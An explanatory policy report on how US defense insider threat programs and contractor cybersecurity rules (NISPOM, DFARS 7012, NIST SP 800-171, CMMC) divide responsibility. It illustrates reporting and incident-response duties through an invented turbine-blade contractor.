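# Insider threat programs and contractor cybersecurity rules in US defense policy: how effort was divided, and what a frontier AI lab could borrow

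## What do the two sets of rules protect, and who runs them?

Insider threat programs and contractor cybersecurity rules are US federal regulations meant to stop the theft of defense technology from private companies. The US Department of Defense (DoD, which since 2025 has also used the name Department of War) buys most of its aircraft, ships, software and maintenance from industry, and its contractors have to keep government secrets on their own premises and computers. The insider threat rules, which grew out of Executive Order 13587 of 2011, deal with people who already have permission to see those secrets. The cybersecurity rules deal with the networks that hold the secrets, through clauses in DoD contracts and a program for checking compliance, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The two sets of rules are run by different offices, checked by different inspectors and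 enforced with different penalties.

### What DoD shares, and how it travels

Sensitive government information comes in two broad grades. Classified information is information the government has formally judged would damage national security if it got out, and it is marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The lower grade is controlled unclassified information (CUI). *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the federal definition of CUI: information that the government holds, or that a company creates or holds on its behalf, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. Engineering drawings are a typical example.

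The definition of CUI excludes information in a company's own systems, however valuable, if it neither came from the government nor arose from work for the government. For example, a blade design that a firm develops with its own money for airline customers is not CUI, even if it is worth more than anything in the firm's defense contracts.

According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), the office that awards a classified contract writes security clauses into it and gives the contractor guidance on what is classified, mainly through a standard form, the DD 254. If the prime contractor, the company that signs with DoD, needs a supplier to see classified material, it gives the supplier the same kind of guidance, and the supplier must hold its own clearance.

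CUI moves much more freely, because nobody needs a clearance to receive it. The prime sends the drawing to a machine shop under a subcontract that repeats the 7012 clause, DoD's main cybersecurity clause (252.204-7012 in the DFARS, DoD's supplement to the federal purchasing rules). The machine shop may send the drawing on to a plating firm under the same terms. Contractors call this flow-down, and in principle it extends the duty to protect the drawing to every company in the supply chain that receives it.

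MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* covers a November 2026 House hearing at which Allison Giddens, co-owner of the Georgia manufacturer Win-Tech, described sending work to specialists such as heat treaters. Customers tell her to share only what the supplier needs, but she said that drawings "can't be neatly separated or redacted" without losing the details that the supplier works from. The heat treater therefore receives the whole drawing and takes on the full compliance burden. Other witnesses said that inconsistent marking leads companies to lock down entire data packages when only a small part needs it. Prime contractors can add to the burden because their subcontract terms may demand more than DoD does, a mismatch that Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* (2026) advises them to look for.

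### Two ways to lose the same drawing

Calder Forge is an invented company with 200 employees that machines turbine blades for a military jet engine. Its most valuable file, a drawing of the cooling channels inside the blade, is controlled unclassified information (CUI).

Suppose a design engineer on the blade program opens the drawing, as he does most weeks, copies it to a personal drive and sells it to a foreign engine maker. This is insider theft, which means theft by someone using access the company gave him.

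Now suppose the engineer is honest. An outsider emails a false invoice to a clerk in purchasing, captures her password when she signs in to read it, moves through the network to the engineering server and copies the drawing. This is network intrusion, or theft by an outsider who breaks into a computer system.

The foreign engine maker gets the same file in both cases, but the defenses against each have little in common. A stronger login would not have stopped the engineer, whose login was genuine. A manager trained to notice sudden debts or odd working hours would have seen nothing wrong with the clerk.

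Official usage is a little different. GAO describes the insider threat that contractors must guard against as including people who do harm with their authorized access "wittingly or unwittingly", so the clerk is arguably an insider threat as well. For counting thefts, it is more useful to classify each case by who took the material. Someone outside the company took the drawing in the clerk's case, so it is an intrusion, regardless of who clicked on the invoice.

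Neither route is specific to weapons. A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Model weights are the numerical parameters a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

### Clearances

A facility clearance is an official finding that a company is eligible for access to classified information. By GAO's figures, about 8,000 of the roughly 12,500 cleared facilities are what officials call "access elsewhere" sites, which keep nothing classified on the premises. Their staff do classified work at government sites or in another contractor's building.

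The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) grants most of these clearances and examines a company's ownership as part of the process. If a foreign interest has the power to direct the company's decisions in a way that could expose secrets or damage its classified work, the company must resolve the problem before it gets a clearance, usually through a formal agreement that limits the foreign owner's influence.

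The clearance brings the company into the National Industrial Security Program as a cleared contractor. President George H. W. Bush created the program by executive order in 1993 to replace various agencies' separate schemes. Its rulebook, the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM), has been a federal regulation since 2021. It requires every cleared contractor to run an insider threat program. DCSA's *Insider Threat* lists the basic duties, which include a senior official in charge, training for cleared employees, controls on classified computer systems, and a way to gather and report relevant information from across the company.

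DCSA checks all this in periodic security reviews. The baseline is every 12 months for sites that hold classified material or have foreign ownership to manage, and every 18 months for the rest, though officials can move a review earlier or later according to risk. They have postponed many reviews. GAO found that 9,611 facilities were due for a review in fiscal year 2023 and that DCSA completed 3,618. DCSA completed 4,634 in fiscal year 2025, still under half of the 2023 requirement.

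A personnel clearance is a decision, made after a background investigation, that a person may have access to classified information up to a given level. To see any particular information at that level, the holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know it. DCSA handles personnel clearances too, because the 2019 reorganization that created it merged the industrial inspectors with the government's main background investigation bureau and DoD's office for deciding clearance cases.

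None of this applies to CUI as such. The engineer at Calder Forge could work on the blade drawing for twenty years without a government background investigation.

### How many companies

DCSA's *Industrial Security* reports about 10,000 cleared companies with 12,500 cleared facilities between them. Official counts vary slightly, and DCSA (2025) put the number of facilities at about 13,000 for fiscal 2024.

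The wider supply base is far larger and harder to count. GAO says DoD relies on about 200,000 companies, roughly three-quarters of them small businesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites an industry association that found nearly 60,000 companies in the domestic base in 2021. A gap that wide probably reflects different definitions of a supplier more than any change in the industry.

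Cleared companies make up one in twenty defense suppliers by DoD's figure and one in six by the association's. Both ratios somewhat overstate the cleared share, because DCSA's 10,000 includes companies cleared for work with other agencies. So at least five-sixths of defense suppliers, and perhaps 95 percent, have no clearance and therefore no duty under the NISPOM to run an insider threat program, though many of them handle CUI.

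### Who is in charge

The intelligence side of DoD runs the insider rules. The Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security directs DCSA, which administers the industrial security program for DoD and 35 other agencies. Together, these agencies account for an estimated 90 to 95 percent of US classified contracts. GAO counted 479 DCSA staff on the industrial security mission in fiscal 2025, 329 of them in the field. Industrial security representatives and information system security professionals do most of the field work. The representatives inspect companies and receive their reports of violations and suspicious contacts, while the system security professionals oversee the computers that hold classified data. The National Archives' Information Security Oversight Office has a policy role, making sure that agencies run a single consistent program.

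Responsibility for the cyber rules is more scattered, and GAO describes how it is divided. DoD's chief information officer oversees the office that manages CMMC and sets its assessment requirements. The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment is responsible for purchasing, including the contracts that contain the cyber clauses. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees contractors' performance, has a small assessment center (DIBCAC). Its government assessors examine the most sensitive companies and the private firms that want to assess others. Below these offices, the manager of each weapons program decides how sensitive the data in a contract will be, and a contracting officer writes the matching CMMC level into the invitation to bid.

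DoD's suspension of the second phase of CMMC in July 2026 shows how this arrangement works. The chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, and the acquisition under secretary, Michael Duffey, explained the decision in CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026). In September, DoD's director of contracting policy issued the instruction that required contracting officers to act on it, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2, DOD CIO Says More*.

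The two sets of rules overlap somewhat. DCSA says it also inspects companies that hold CUI connected with classified contracts, so a single drawing at a cleared company can concern both programs. But the two chains of command meet only at the top of the department, where the Secretary of Defense is executive agent for the industrial security program and also oversees CMMC.

### Clearance conditions and contract clauses

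Executive Order 13587 binds federal agencies. A 2016 amendment to the NISPOM, known as Change 2, extended its approach to companies. Since then, a company has needed an insider threat program to hold a facility clearance. Classified contracts contain a security clause, but the serious sanctions apply to the clearance. DCSA can invalidate it, which cuts the company off from new classified contracts and material while it fixes the problem, and can revoke it if the company will not or cannot improve.

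The 7012 and CMMC clauses are contract terms, so they bind a company that signs them whether or not it has a clearance. The government enforces them mainly through money. A contractor that bills DoD while knowingly falling short of its cybersecurity terms risks a case under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes one such case. ILC Dover and a sister company settled allegations that they had stored defense documents with a noncompliant cloud provider and lacked required security plans, and the Justice Department did not need to show that any files had been stolen.

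A cleared contractor that handles CUI must follow both sets of rules. The typical supplier is uncleared, so only the cybersecurity clauses apply to it.

### Timeline, 2010 to December 2026

The dates for the contractor insider program come from DCSA, and those for CMMC up to 2025 come from GAO. For 2026, MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026) reports the suspension, and Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) covers the task force's proposals.

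| Date | People and clearances | Contractor networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Chelsea Manning passes classified files to WikiLeaks | |
| October 2011 | President Obama signs Executive Order 13587 | |
| November 2012 | White House issues the National Insider Threat Policy | |
| June 2013 | Newspapers begin publishing Edward Snowden's documents | |
| September 2013 | Washington Navy Yard shooting | |
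| November 2013 | | DoD issues the first version of the 7012 clause |
| August 2015 | | DoD widens the clause by interim rule |
| May 2016 | NISPOM Change 2 takes effect | |
| October 2016 | | DoD issues a revised 7012 clause |
| December 2016 | Inspectors begin checking contractors' insider programs | |
| 2019 | DoD forms DCSA | DoD's inspector general reports on contractor networks |
| 2020 | | DoD establishes CMMC |
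| 2021 | The NISPOM becomes a federal regulation | DoD announces a simplified CMMC |
| October 2024 | | DoD publishes the CMMC program rule |
| November 2025 | | CMMC Phase 1 begins |
| March 2026 | | GAO reports on CMMC |
| April 2026 | GAO reports on DCSA's industrial security work | |
| July 2026 | | DoD suspends CMMC Phase 2 |
| September 2026 | | DoD orders third-party assessments out of contracts |
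| October 2026 | | CMMC task force outlines short- and medium-term steps |
| November 2026 | | ILC settlement; House hearing on CUI marking |

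## What did Executive Order 13587 and the 2016 NISPOM change require?

Executive Order 13587 required every federal agency that uses classified networks to run an insider threat program. In 2016, NISPOM Change 2 gave cleared contractors a smaller version of that duty. Both deal mostly with management, such as who is in charge, which departments must share their records, and who must be told about a worrying employee.

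### The leaks and the shooting

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior Army intelligence analyst near Baghdad, copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables and gave them to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, agencies had opened many of their files to one another so that analysts could connect scattered clues. As a result, Manning could read State Department cables from all over the world with a clearance and a login.

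President Obama's October 2011 order, *Structural Reforms To Improve the Security of Classified Networks* (White House, 2011), preserved the sharing of classified information. It set agencies the goals of getting that information to authorized users immediately and keeping it safe.

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, an employee of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA). That September, Aaron Alexis, a computer technician with a Secret clearance who worked for a DoD subcontractor, shot and killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard. The Navy's investigation found that managers at his employer had known of his alarming behavior weeks earlier and had not reported it to the government.

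Accounts differ on what prompted Change 2. DCSA describes it as a response to the shooting. In *Insider Threat Programs*, the lawyer Laura Jehl attributed much of the impetus to large data thefts such as Snowden's. Neither can be the whole explanation, because the White House had issued a national insider threat policy in November 2012, before both. An earlier DCSA notice, *Information on Pending Insider-Threat Program Requirements for Industry*, describes the then-pending change only as a way to apply that policy to cleared companies.

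### The 2011 order

The order requires each agency head to name a senior official to oversee the sharing and protection of classified information, set up an insider threat program, assess the agency's compliance every year, and give outside assessors the information they need.

The order places a steering committee above the agencies, with co-chairs from the Office of Management and Budget and the National Security Staff. The committee receives the self-assessments and reports to the president at least once a year. The Secretary of Defense and the director of the NSA jointly write the technical rules for classified networks.

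The Insider Threat Task Force, under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, was the body that mattered most for contractors. It had one year to write minimum standards that would bind the whole executive branch. It also assesses agencies' programs independently, but its staff must consult the head of another agency before examining that agency's facilities or systems.

Executive Order 13587 covered contractors' employees when they used government-controlled networks (National Counterintelligence and Security Center, *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*, 2011). It placed no requirements on the companies themselves.

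### The 2012 standards and DoD's own program

The standards came out on November 21, 2012, about six weeks past the one-year deadline. Obama's covering memorandum, reprinted by the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, lists espionage, violent acts and unauthorized disclosure as the threats. The accompanying policy gave agencies 180 days to establish a program that could monitor employees' activity on classified networks, evaluate personnel security information, analyze the combined information centrally, and train the workforce.

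The last of these requires the most of an organization because different offices hold the relevant information. The personnel office may know about a disciplinary hearing, the security office about an unlocked safe, and the network team about midnight downloads. The standards therefore direct agency heads to give program staff access to "all relevant databases and files", as quoted in beSpacific's *National Insider Threat Policy*. According to beSpacific, the government released the text only after someone outside the government had obtained it.

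User activity monitoring means recording and reviewing what identified people do on a computer system. Commercial tools can capture keystrokes, screens, messages and copies of files. *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), traces the government's monitoring duty to the 2012 standards and turns it into specifications for classified systems. The detailed requirements are in Directive 504 from the Committee on National Security Systems. ODNI's *NITTF Policy & Legal* marks that directive as not approved for public release, so outsiders cannot readily check how closely the government watches its users.

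DoD applied the policy to itself in September 2014 with Directive 5205.16. In December 2024 it replaced the directive with an instruction of the same number, *The DoD Insider Threat Program* (2024). Every military service and defense agency now runs an insider threat "hub", a team of analysts who combine data from personnel files, security incidents, law enforcement, counterintelligence, inspectors general, publicly available information and network monitoring. DoD defines an insider as anyone who has or once had authorized access to its information, facilities, networks, people or resources.

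Monitoring is uneven even within DoD. The instruction requires it on classified systems but lets each component decide on the use of monitoring tools on unclassified ones, based on its priorities and assessment of risk. The instruction also incorporates an August 2023 memorandum that ordered a "stand-down" of user activity monitoring on the department's main unclassified network.

### What Change 2 asked of contractors

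DoD published Change 2 to the NISPOM on May 18, 2016. Three days later, the Defense Security Service, which later became DCSA, issued guidance in its *Industrial Security Letter* (2016), number 2016-02. Companies had until November 30 to write an insider threat plan and begin carrying it out.

The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) later turned the manual into a regulation, 32 CFR Part 117. It took effect on February 24, 2021, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Insider Threat Program for Licensees*. Most of the insider threat duties now appear in *§ 117.7 Procedures* and *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*, while the rules on training and computers are in other sections of Part 117.

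| Duty | The 2016 letter | Part 117 in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior official | Appoint a cleared US citizen employee with authority to run the program | The company's top manager makes the appointment in writing and stays accountable for security |
| Written plan | Have a plan by November 30, 2016, and self-certify it | Establish and maintain a program; a corporate group with a single program must submit an implementation plan |
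| Gathering and combining records | Be able to draw on human resources, security, computer security and legal departments | Gather, combine and report "relevant and available information" |
| Training | Program staff within 30 days of taking up the work; cleared employees before access and then yearly | The same timing for cleared employees; staff training follows agency guidance |
| User activity monitoring | Install the controls that inspectors prescribe on classified systems | Have policies for monitoring, "either automated or manual", and limit who can read the logs |
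| Self-inspection | A senior manager certifies each year that the company has done one | The same, plus a formal report, corrective action and a briefing for other key managers |
| Reporting | Report relevant and credible information about cleared employees | Report to the FBI or DCSA depending on the matter; make no reports based on rumor |

Part 117 kept nearly all of this, and what it dropped was mostly detail. Section 117.7 covers the insider program in one sentence, which refers companies to the 2011 order, the 2012 standards and agency guidance. The description of what a plan must contain is still in the 2016 letter.

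In a small company, the senior official may also be the facility security officer, the employee who runs day-to-day security for classified work. Combining the roles saves a salary but leaves one fewer person to notice problems. A corporate group may appoint one official for all its cleared companies, though each company must make the appointment separately.

The letter limits reportable information to matters covered by the 13 adjudicative guidelines, which the government uses to decide who may hold a clearance. The guidelines cover subjects such as foreign influence, financial problems, drug use, criminal conduct and mishandling protected information. The letter also defines an insider as a *cleared* person with authorized access, and it includes harm to the company's own information only where that harm affects the duty to protect classified information. The program therefore may not have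 to look for a cleared engineer who sells his employer's unclassified trade secrets, even if the sale does serious damage.

The law firm Steptoe objected that the government wanted contractors to predict the future by finding a "risk" or "potential" threat before anyone had done anything. That is hard to do when thieves are rare. Suppose a firm has 10,000 cleared employees, one of whom is a thief, and a warning sign such as weekend log-ins flags 90% of thieves and 1% of honest employees. It would flag about 100 honest people and probably the thief. If a second sign, such as serious debt, were equally accurate and independent of the first, only about one honest person would show both.

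These rates are invented, but they illustrate why the rules require combining records. Combining them is less reliable when the warning signs are not independent, which is often the case. For example, an employee going through a divorce may fall into debt and start working odd hours for the same innocent reason.

### One case at Calder Forge

Suppose Calder Forge, the turbine-blade maker, wins a Secret contract and gets a facility clearance. It keeps the classified drawings on six workstations that are not connected to the rest of its network. Ruth is both the facility security officer and the insider threat senior official.

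One Monday the manager of the classified system reads the weekend's log. Paul, a cleared engineer, opened 180 files on Saturday night, most of them for a part he does not work on, and copied some to a disc. Earlier that month, the payroll clerk received a court order to deduct an unpaid debt from Paul's wages.

The system manager has the log and payroll has the court order, but neither can see the other's record. Paul's supervisor may know of a good reason for the downloads, such as a rush job on the second part. Ruth is the only person whose job is to put this together, and she can do it only if the others tell her what they know.

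On a straightforward reading of the rules, her first obligation is to report the debt to DCSA as adverse information, even if the downloads turn out to be innocent. Financial problems fall under the 13 guidelines, and a court order is documentary evidence rather than rumor.

If the disc is reported as a security violation involving classified information, the company must begin a preliminary inquiry immediately. If the inquiry confirms that classified material is lost or compromised, Ruth must promptly send DCSA an initial report. A final report must then name the person responsible, give the disciplinary action and the reasons for the company's conclusion, and indicate whether he acted deliberately, was negligent or had shown a pattern of carelessness.

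If the facts suggest "actual, probable, or possible" espionage, Ruth must also write promptly to the nearest FBI field office and send DCSA a copy. She may telephone first, and she does not need proof. When the government investigates, Calder Forge must hand over Paul's personnel, security and computer records on request and arrange private interviews with his colleagues.

Calder Forge can cut off Paul's access to the drawings while this goes on, because he no longer needs to see them for his work. The government decides what happens to his clearance. Even if he resigns on Tuesday, Ruth has to report the adverse information.

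The case could stall in several places before it reaches DCSA. The payroll clerk may regard the court order as private, or may never have heard of the insider threat program. If the company relies on manual log checks, a busy system manager may not read Saturday's log for a month, and Part 117 sets no interval for these checks. Ruth may dismiss the case because Paul is a friend, and there is no separate security officer to disagree with her. Once the report is in, the government decides what to do next, and it may know something about Paul that Ruth does not.

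### Vetting, self-reporting and the central analysis center

Continuous vetting lets the government monitor people like Paul directly. Clearance holders used to be reinvestigated every five or ten years, depending on their level of access. DCSA now runs automated checks of criminal, financial and other records between investigations and looks into any alerts. By late 2021, DoD had enrolled its cleared population, about 3.6 million people including contractors.

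A check of this kind could reveal Paul's debt before payroll noticed it, but it would not show that he had opened 180 files on a Saturday night, because only the company's log recorded that.

Clearance holders must also report on themselves. Security Executive Agent Directive 3, which Part 117 applies to contractors and their cleared employees, requires clearance holders to report foreign travel, continuing close contact with foreigners, arrests, bankruptcy, seriously overdue debts and similar matters. They must also report certain worrying conduct by other clearance holders. Paul should have told Ruth about his debt once it was seriously overdue. An honest employee may report such a debt and keep his clearance, but one who is stealing has a strong reason to hide it.

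After the Navy Yard shooting, DoD set up the DoD Insider Threat Management and Analysis Center to collect serious cases from across the department. The 2024 instruction cancelled the center's separate charter and gave its work to DCSA's director. Hubs must now send DCSA any case that meets a set threshold, and DCSA provides them with analysis, a hotline and advice from specialists in violent behavior.

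### How well the programs have worked

Most of the public evidence concerns whether programs exist and follow the rules. GAO's *Insider Threats* (2015) examined six DoD components and found that all had begun implementing the minimum standards. Only three had established a baseline of normal computer activity, without which unusual activity is hard to identify. GAO attributed this to a lack of DoD guidance on steps beyond the minimum.

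In 2022 the DoD inspector general reported that components did not consistently send cases to the central analysis center. This is a more serious weakness than a missing policy document, because the center was supposed to catch people whose records are scattered across several commands.

The best-documented failure is the case of Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit. He posted classified documents to a chat group on Discord, a messaging platform. Federal agents arrested him in April 2023, and a court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

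According to the Air Force inspector general's report, published that December, colleagues had seen him reading intelligence he did not need for his job and, once, writing notes from it. Supervisors told him to stop. Some members of the unit knew of as many as four such incidents, and a smaller group who knew more held back details because they feared that security officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that reporting the incidents properly would probably have shortened the leak by several months. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

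The report also criticized weak supervision of the night shift, when staff could print classified documents with nobody checking. Better monitoring might have helped, but several people already had the kind of information it is meant to produce and withheld it from the officials who could have used it. In the Navy Yard case a decade earlier, people at a private company had also withheld such information.

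Teixeira served in a military unit, so his case tests the government's program and is only indirect evidence about Change 2. The main check on contractors is DCSA's security review, which has covered insider threat programs since December 2016, though DCSA has postponed many reviews. Passing a review shows that a company has an official, a plan and training records, but not how many thefts the program prevented. Neither the order nor Change 2 requires anyone to estimate that number.

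The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) treats meeting the minimum standards as only a first step. DoD went further in the 2024 instruction, requiring its components to report data on the "efficacy" of their programs. Part 117 does not require contractors to report such data.

### Privacy and whistleblowers

Change 2 created a dilemma for employers. If they don't report a troubled employee, they may be hiding another attacker like Alexis, but if they do and he loses his clearance, he may lose his career too. In the National Law Review's *Insider Threat Programs*, Jehl predicted that this would lead to litigation. *Cybersecurity Making Inside Jobs Less Likely*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, makes the related complaint that the government's guidance lacks specifics.

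Part 117 gives companies some legal protection. It cites *Becker v. Philco*, a 1967 federal appeals decision, for the principle that a contractor may not be liable for defamation over reports that the rules require. This helps Ruth, who would otherwise have good reason not to pursue the matter, more than it helps Paul. The rule mentions only defamation, so an employee who believes his company singled him out because of his religion or birthplace could try another kind of claim.

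The safeguards for employees are mostly procedural. Under the 2012 policy, agencies must consult lawyers and privacy officials. Contractors must train program staff in privacy law and the consequences of misusing records, restrict access to monitoring logs, and warn users about monitoring through banners and user agreements. Those users have in effect accepted that monitoring results can be used against them in criminal, security or administrative cases.

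Section 7(e) of the executive order bars the programs it creates from trying to deter or detect disclosures that are lawful and protected under the whistleblower statutes. Contractors must also tell their employees about government hotlines where they can report security problems without fear of reprisal. These provisions do not protect someone who gives classified files to a newspaper, whatever the files reveal.

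The protection is weakest in practice when the company doing the monitoring is also the subject of the complaint. An employee who writes to an inspector general from a monitored workstation may leave a copy of the message in her employer's logs. Section 7(e) forbids using the program to find her, but the order creates no right she can enforce in court, so she would have to rely on the whistleblower statutes themselves.

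### The position in 2025 and 2026

DCSA has been working on a way to judge how good a contractor's program is, not just whether it exists. Its plan has five principles: program management; awareness training; access to information; user activity monitoring; and integration, analysis and response. These principles follow the task force's framework for mature agency programs. If DCSA applies them seriously, an inspector at Calder Forge could ask Ruth how a court order gets from payroll to her desk. Today she might only need to produce a plan.

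The plan depends on a new industrial security letter that would explain the principles and replace the one from 2016. DCSA's insider threat page lists the new letter as still in progress and the 2016 letter as current.

The training requirement changed slightly on July 1, 2025. Newly appointed program staff must now take either DCSA's updated curriculum or a company course that covers the topics in Part 117 (DCSA, 2025).

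The national task force's future is less clear. It is part of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which ODNI was considering shrinking or closing, according to Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025). The task force's web page, ODNI's *National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF)*, is now on an archive site that ODNI no longer updates. Neither fact shows that the task force has closed. The order that created it still underpins Part 117, and DoD's 2024 instruction still lists it as one of the two bodies that can independently assess the department's programs. The other, DCSA, also runs services for those programs, so a smaller task force would leave DoD with less outside scrutiny.

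## What must a contractor do under the DFARS cyber clauses?

Under the 7012 clause, a contractor must secure every computer system that holds covered defense information, report cyber incidents to DoD within 72 hours of discovery, and help DoD find out what an intruder took. Covered defense information is essentially CUI that DoD supplies for a contract, or that the contractor creates or handles while carrying it out. Since 2020, contractors have also had to score their own security and send DoD the result.

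### From 2013 to the 2017 deadline

The first version of the clause, issued in November 2013, applied only to unclassified technical data with a military or space use, such as engineering drawings and source code. Contractors had to apply about 50 controls from SP 800-53, the catalogue that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes for the government's own systems. The clause already required them to report incidents within 72 hours.

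Two statutes underlie the reporting duty. Section 941 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2013 (now 10 U.S.C. 393) required DoD to make cleared contractors report successful penetrations of their networks. Section 1632 of the fiscal 2015 act (now 10 U.S.C. 391) did the same for "operationally critical" contractors, such as the airlines and shipping companies that would move troops in a war. Neither covers an uncleared machine shop that only makes parts, so its duty to report comes from its contract.

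DoD's interim rule of August 2015 (Federal Register, 2015) renamed the clause and extended it to covered defense information. It also replaced the 2013 list of controls with NIST SP 800-171, then two months old, and required contractors to meet the new standard immediately. After companies objected, a second interim rule in December 2015 gave them until December 31, 2017. The final rule of October 2016 kept that deadline and exempted contracts solely for off-the-shelf products.

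In September 2017 DoD's head of contracting policy told buyers that a company could show it had implemented the standard with a system security plan, which describes how it meets each requirement, and plans of action for the requirements it did not yet meet. A company could therefore meet the deadline with large gaps, as long as it documented them, and DoD had no routine way to check the documents.

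### What NIST SP 800-171 asks for

Revision 2, the version DoD uses, has 110 requirements in 14 groups, including access control, audit logs, incident response and physical protection. The requirements are meant to keep information confidential, so a company could meet all 110 and still have to stop production during a power failure. Most describe a result and leave the method to the company. For example, a company must limit system access to authorized users, but it can choose the software.

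A few requirements concern insiders. Companies must screen people before giving them access to systems with CUI, cut off access when employees leave, and train staff to recognize signs of an insider threat. The standard does not require companies to have anyone like Ruth, whose job at Calder Forge includes comparing payroll records with computer logs.

### The first 72 hours

Suppose Calder Forge was making the blades as a subcontractor to an engine manufacturer when an outsider used a purchasing clerk's stolen password to copy the blade drawing. The times below are invented, but the duties come from the codified clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024).

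At 9 a.m. on Monday, the IT manager sees that the clerk's account signed in from abroad overnight and opened the engineering server. The 72 hours to report start now, even if the intruder has been inside for months. The definition of a cyber incident includes a "potentially adverse effect" on a system, so Calder Forge cannot wait for proof that the drawing was taken.

By 10 a.m. he has disabled the account and disconnected the server. He wants to wipe the server and restore it from a backup so the engineers can work again by lunch. Because wiping it would destroy the evidence, the company must first make an image, or complete copy, of every system it knows the intruder affected, and keep any relevant records of network traffic.

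The review takes the rest of Monday and Tuesday. Calder Forge has to identify which computers, servers, accounts and specific data were compromised, and check other systems on its network that the intruder may have reached. On Tuesday evening the IT manager isolates a small program that was sending files out. He must submit it to the DoD Cyber Crime Center (DC3), and under the clause he may not send it to the contracting officer.

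Calder Forge has to file its report on DoD's website by 9 a.m. on Thursday, even if the review isn't finished. Filing requires a DoD-approved digital certificate. A company that waits until Monday to apply for one could lose much of its 72 hours, so contractors need to prepare for this duty before an incident occurs.

An insider can trigger the same reporting duty. The clause's definition of "compromise" includes copying information to unauthorized media, so the engineer who sold the drawing may also have caused a reportable incident if he used the company network to get it. Calder Forge would have to report the incident only after noticing it.

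### What DoD does with the report

DC3 sends the report by encrypted email to the contracting officers for the affected contracts, and they notify the program offices that depend on the work. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) sets out these steps. If several contracts are involved, the affected parts of DoD agree on one contracting officer to deal with the company.

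Calder Forge must keep its system images for at least 90 days after it files, so that DoD can request them or decline. DoD can also ask for any other information or equipment access its forensic analysts need.

A program office may then carry out a damage assessment, which focuses on the lost information and much less on how the intruder got in. For the blade drawing, the office would ask whether the cooling design would help a foreign manufacturer build a hotter-running engine, and whether it shows an adversary a weakness. At the end, the office reports to the contracting officer on the steps taken to close the incident. The clause does not require DoD to assess every loss or to tell Calder Forge what it concluded.

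Reporting an incident carries some risk for the company. Contracting officers may not treat a report, by itself, as evidence of poor security. But the program office can request a compliance assessment, and the officer must then ask how the company had implemented NIST SP 800-171 and whether any controls were missing at the time. A company with many gaps has reason to fear those questions. It is also less likely to face them, because the duty to report begins only when a company discovers an incident, and companies with poor logs discover fewer incidents.

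### What other companies learn

Calder Forge must give the engine manufacturer the incident number that DoD assigns, as soon as practicable. The 7012 clause does not require a subcontractor to send its customer the report itself, so the manufacturer may learn very little about the incident. A prime contractor that wants details has to require them in the subcontract.

DoD may share information from the report with organizations whose missions the information affects, with investigators, and with companies in its voluntary threat-sharing program for defense contractors. DoD must try to remove details that identify the victim or reveal its trade secrets, unless the recipient needs them. So a plating firm that holds the same drawing might receive a warning about the intruder's methods without learning that Calder Forge was the victim or that the drawing was stolen. Until 2024, DoD admitted only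 cleared contractors to the program, which excluded most of the supply chain.

The government has also had gaps in sharing incident information internally. GAO reported in *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022) that DoD had not decided whether to share information about contractor incidents found by its cybersecurity service providers with everyone who needed to know.

### Suppliers and cloud providers

When Calder Forge passes the 7012 clause down to a supplier, it may change only the names of the parties. It must also decide whether the material the supplier needs still counts as covered, and consult the contracting officer if necessary. The supplier reports its own incidents directly to DoD.

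The rules for cloud companies are different, since a large one is unlikely to sign a machine shop's terms. Calder Forge must ensure that its provider meets security requirements equivalent to the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the government's approval program for cloud services. The provider must also comply with the clause's rules on reporting, malware, preserving system images and giving DoD access. Since January 2024, DoD has read "equivalent" strictly, requiring an outside assessor to confirm that a provider without FedRAMP approval meets every requirement in the baseline. An ordinary business email account can fail this test, and a small company may not realize that the rule covers drawings attached to its messages.

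### Scoring yourself

An interim rule that took effect on November 30, 2020, required contractors to assess themselves against NIST SP 800-171 and post their scores in a DoD database, the Supplier Performance Risk System. A posted score is valid for up to three years.

A company starts with 110 points and subtracts points for each requirement it has not met. It subtracts 5 if the gap could let an intruder take over the network or steal CUI, 3 if the effect is more confined, and 1 if the effect is limited or indirect. The deductions add up to 313, so the lowest possible score is −203. A company without a system security plan cannot calculate a score.

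Two requirements allow partial credit. The first is multifactor authentication, which requires a user to provide something besides a password, such as a code from a device. A company that uses it only for remote users and administrators loses 3 points instead of 5. The second is validated encryption, which means that an accredited laboratory has tested the encryption module and the government has certified it. A company loses 5 points if it has no encryption and 3 if its encryption isn't certified, however strong it is.

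| Multifactor authentication | Validated encryption | Unvalidated encryption | No encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 110 | 107 | 105 |
| Remote users and administrators only | 107 | 104 | 102 |
| Nobody | 105 | 102 | 100 |

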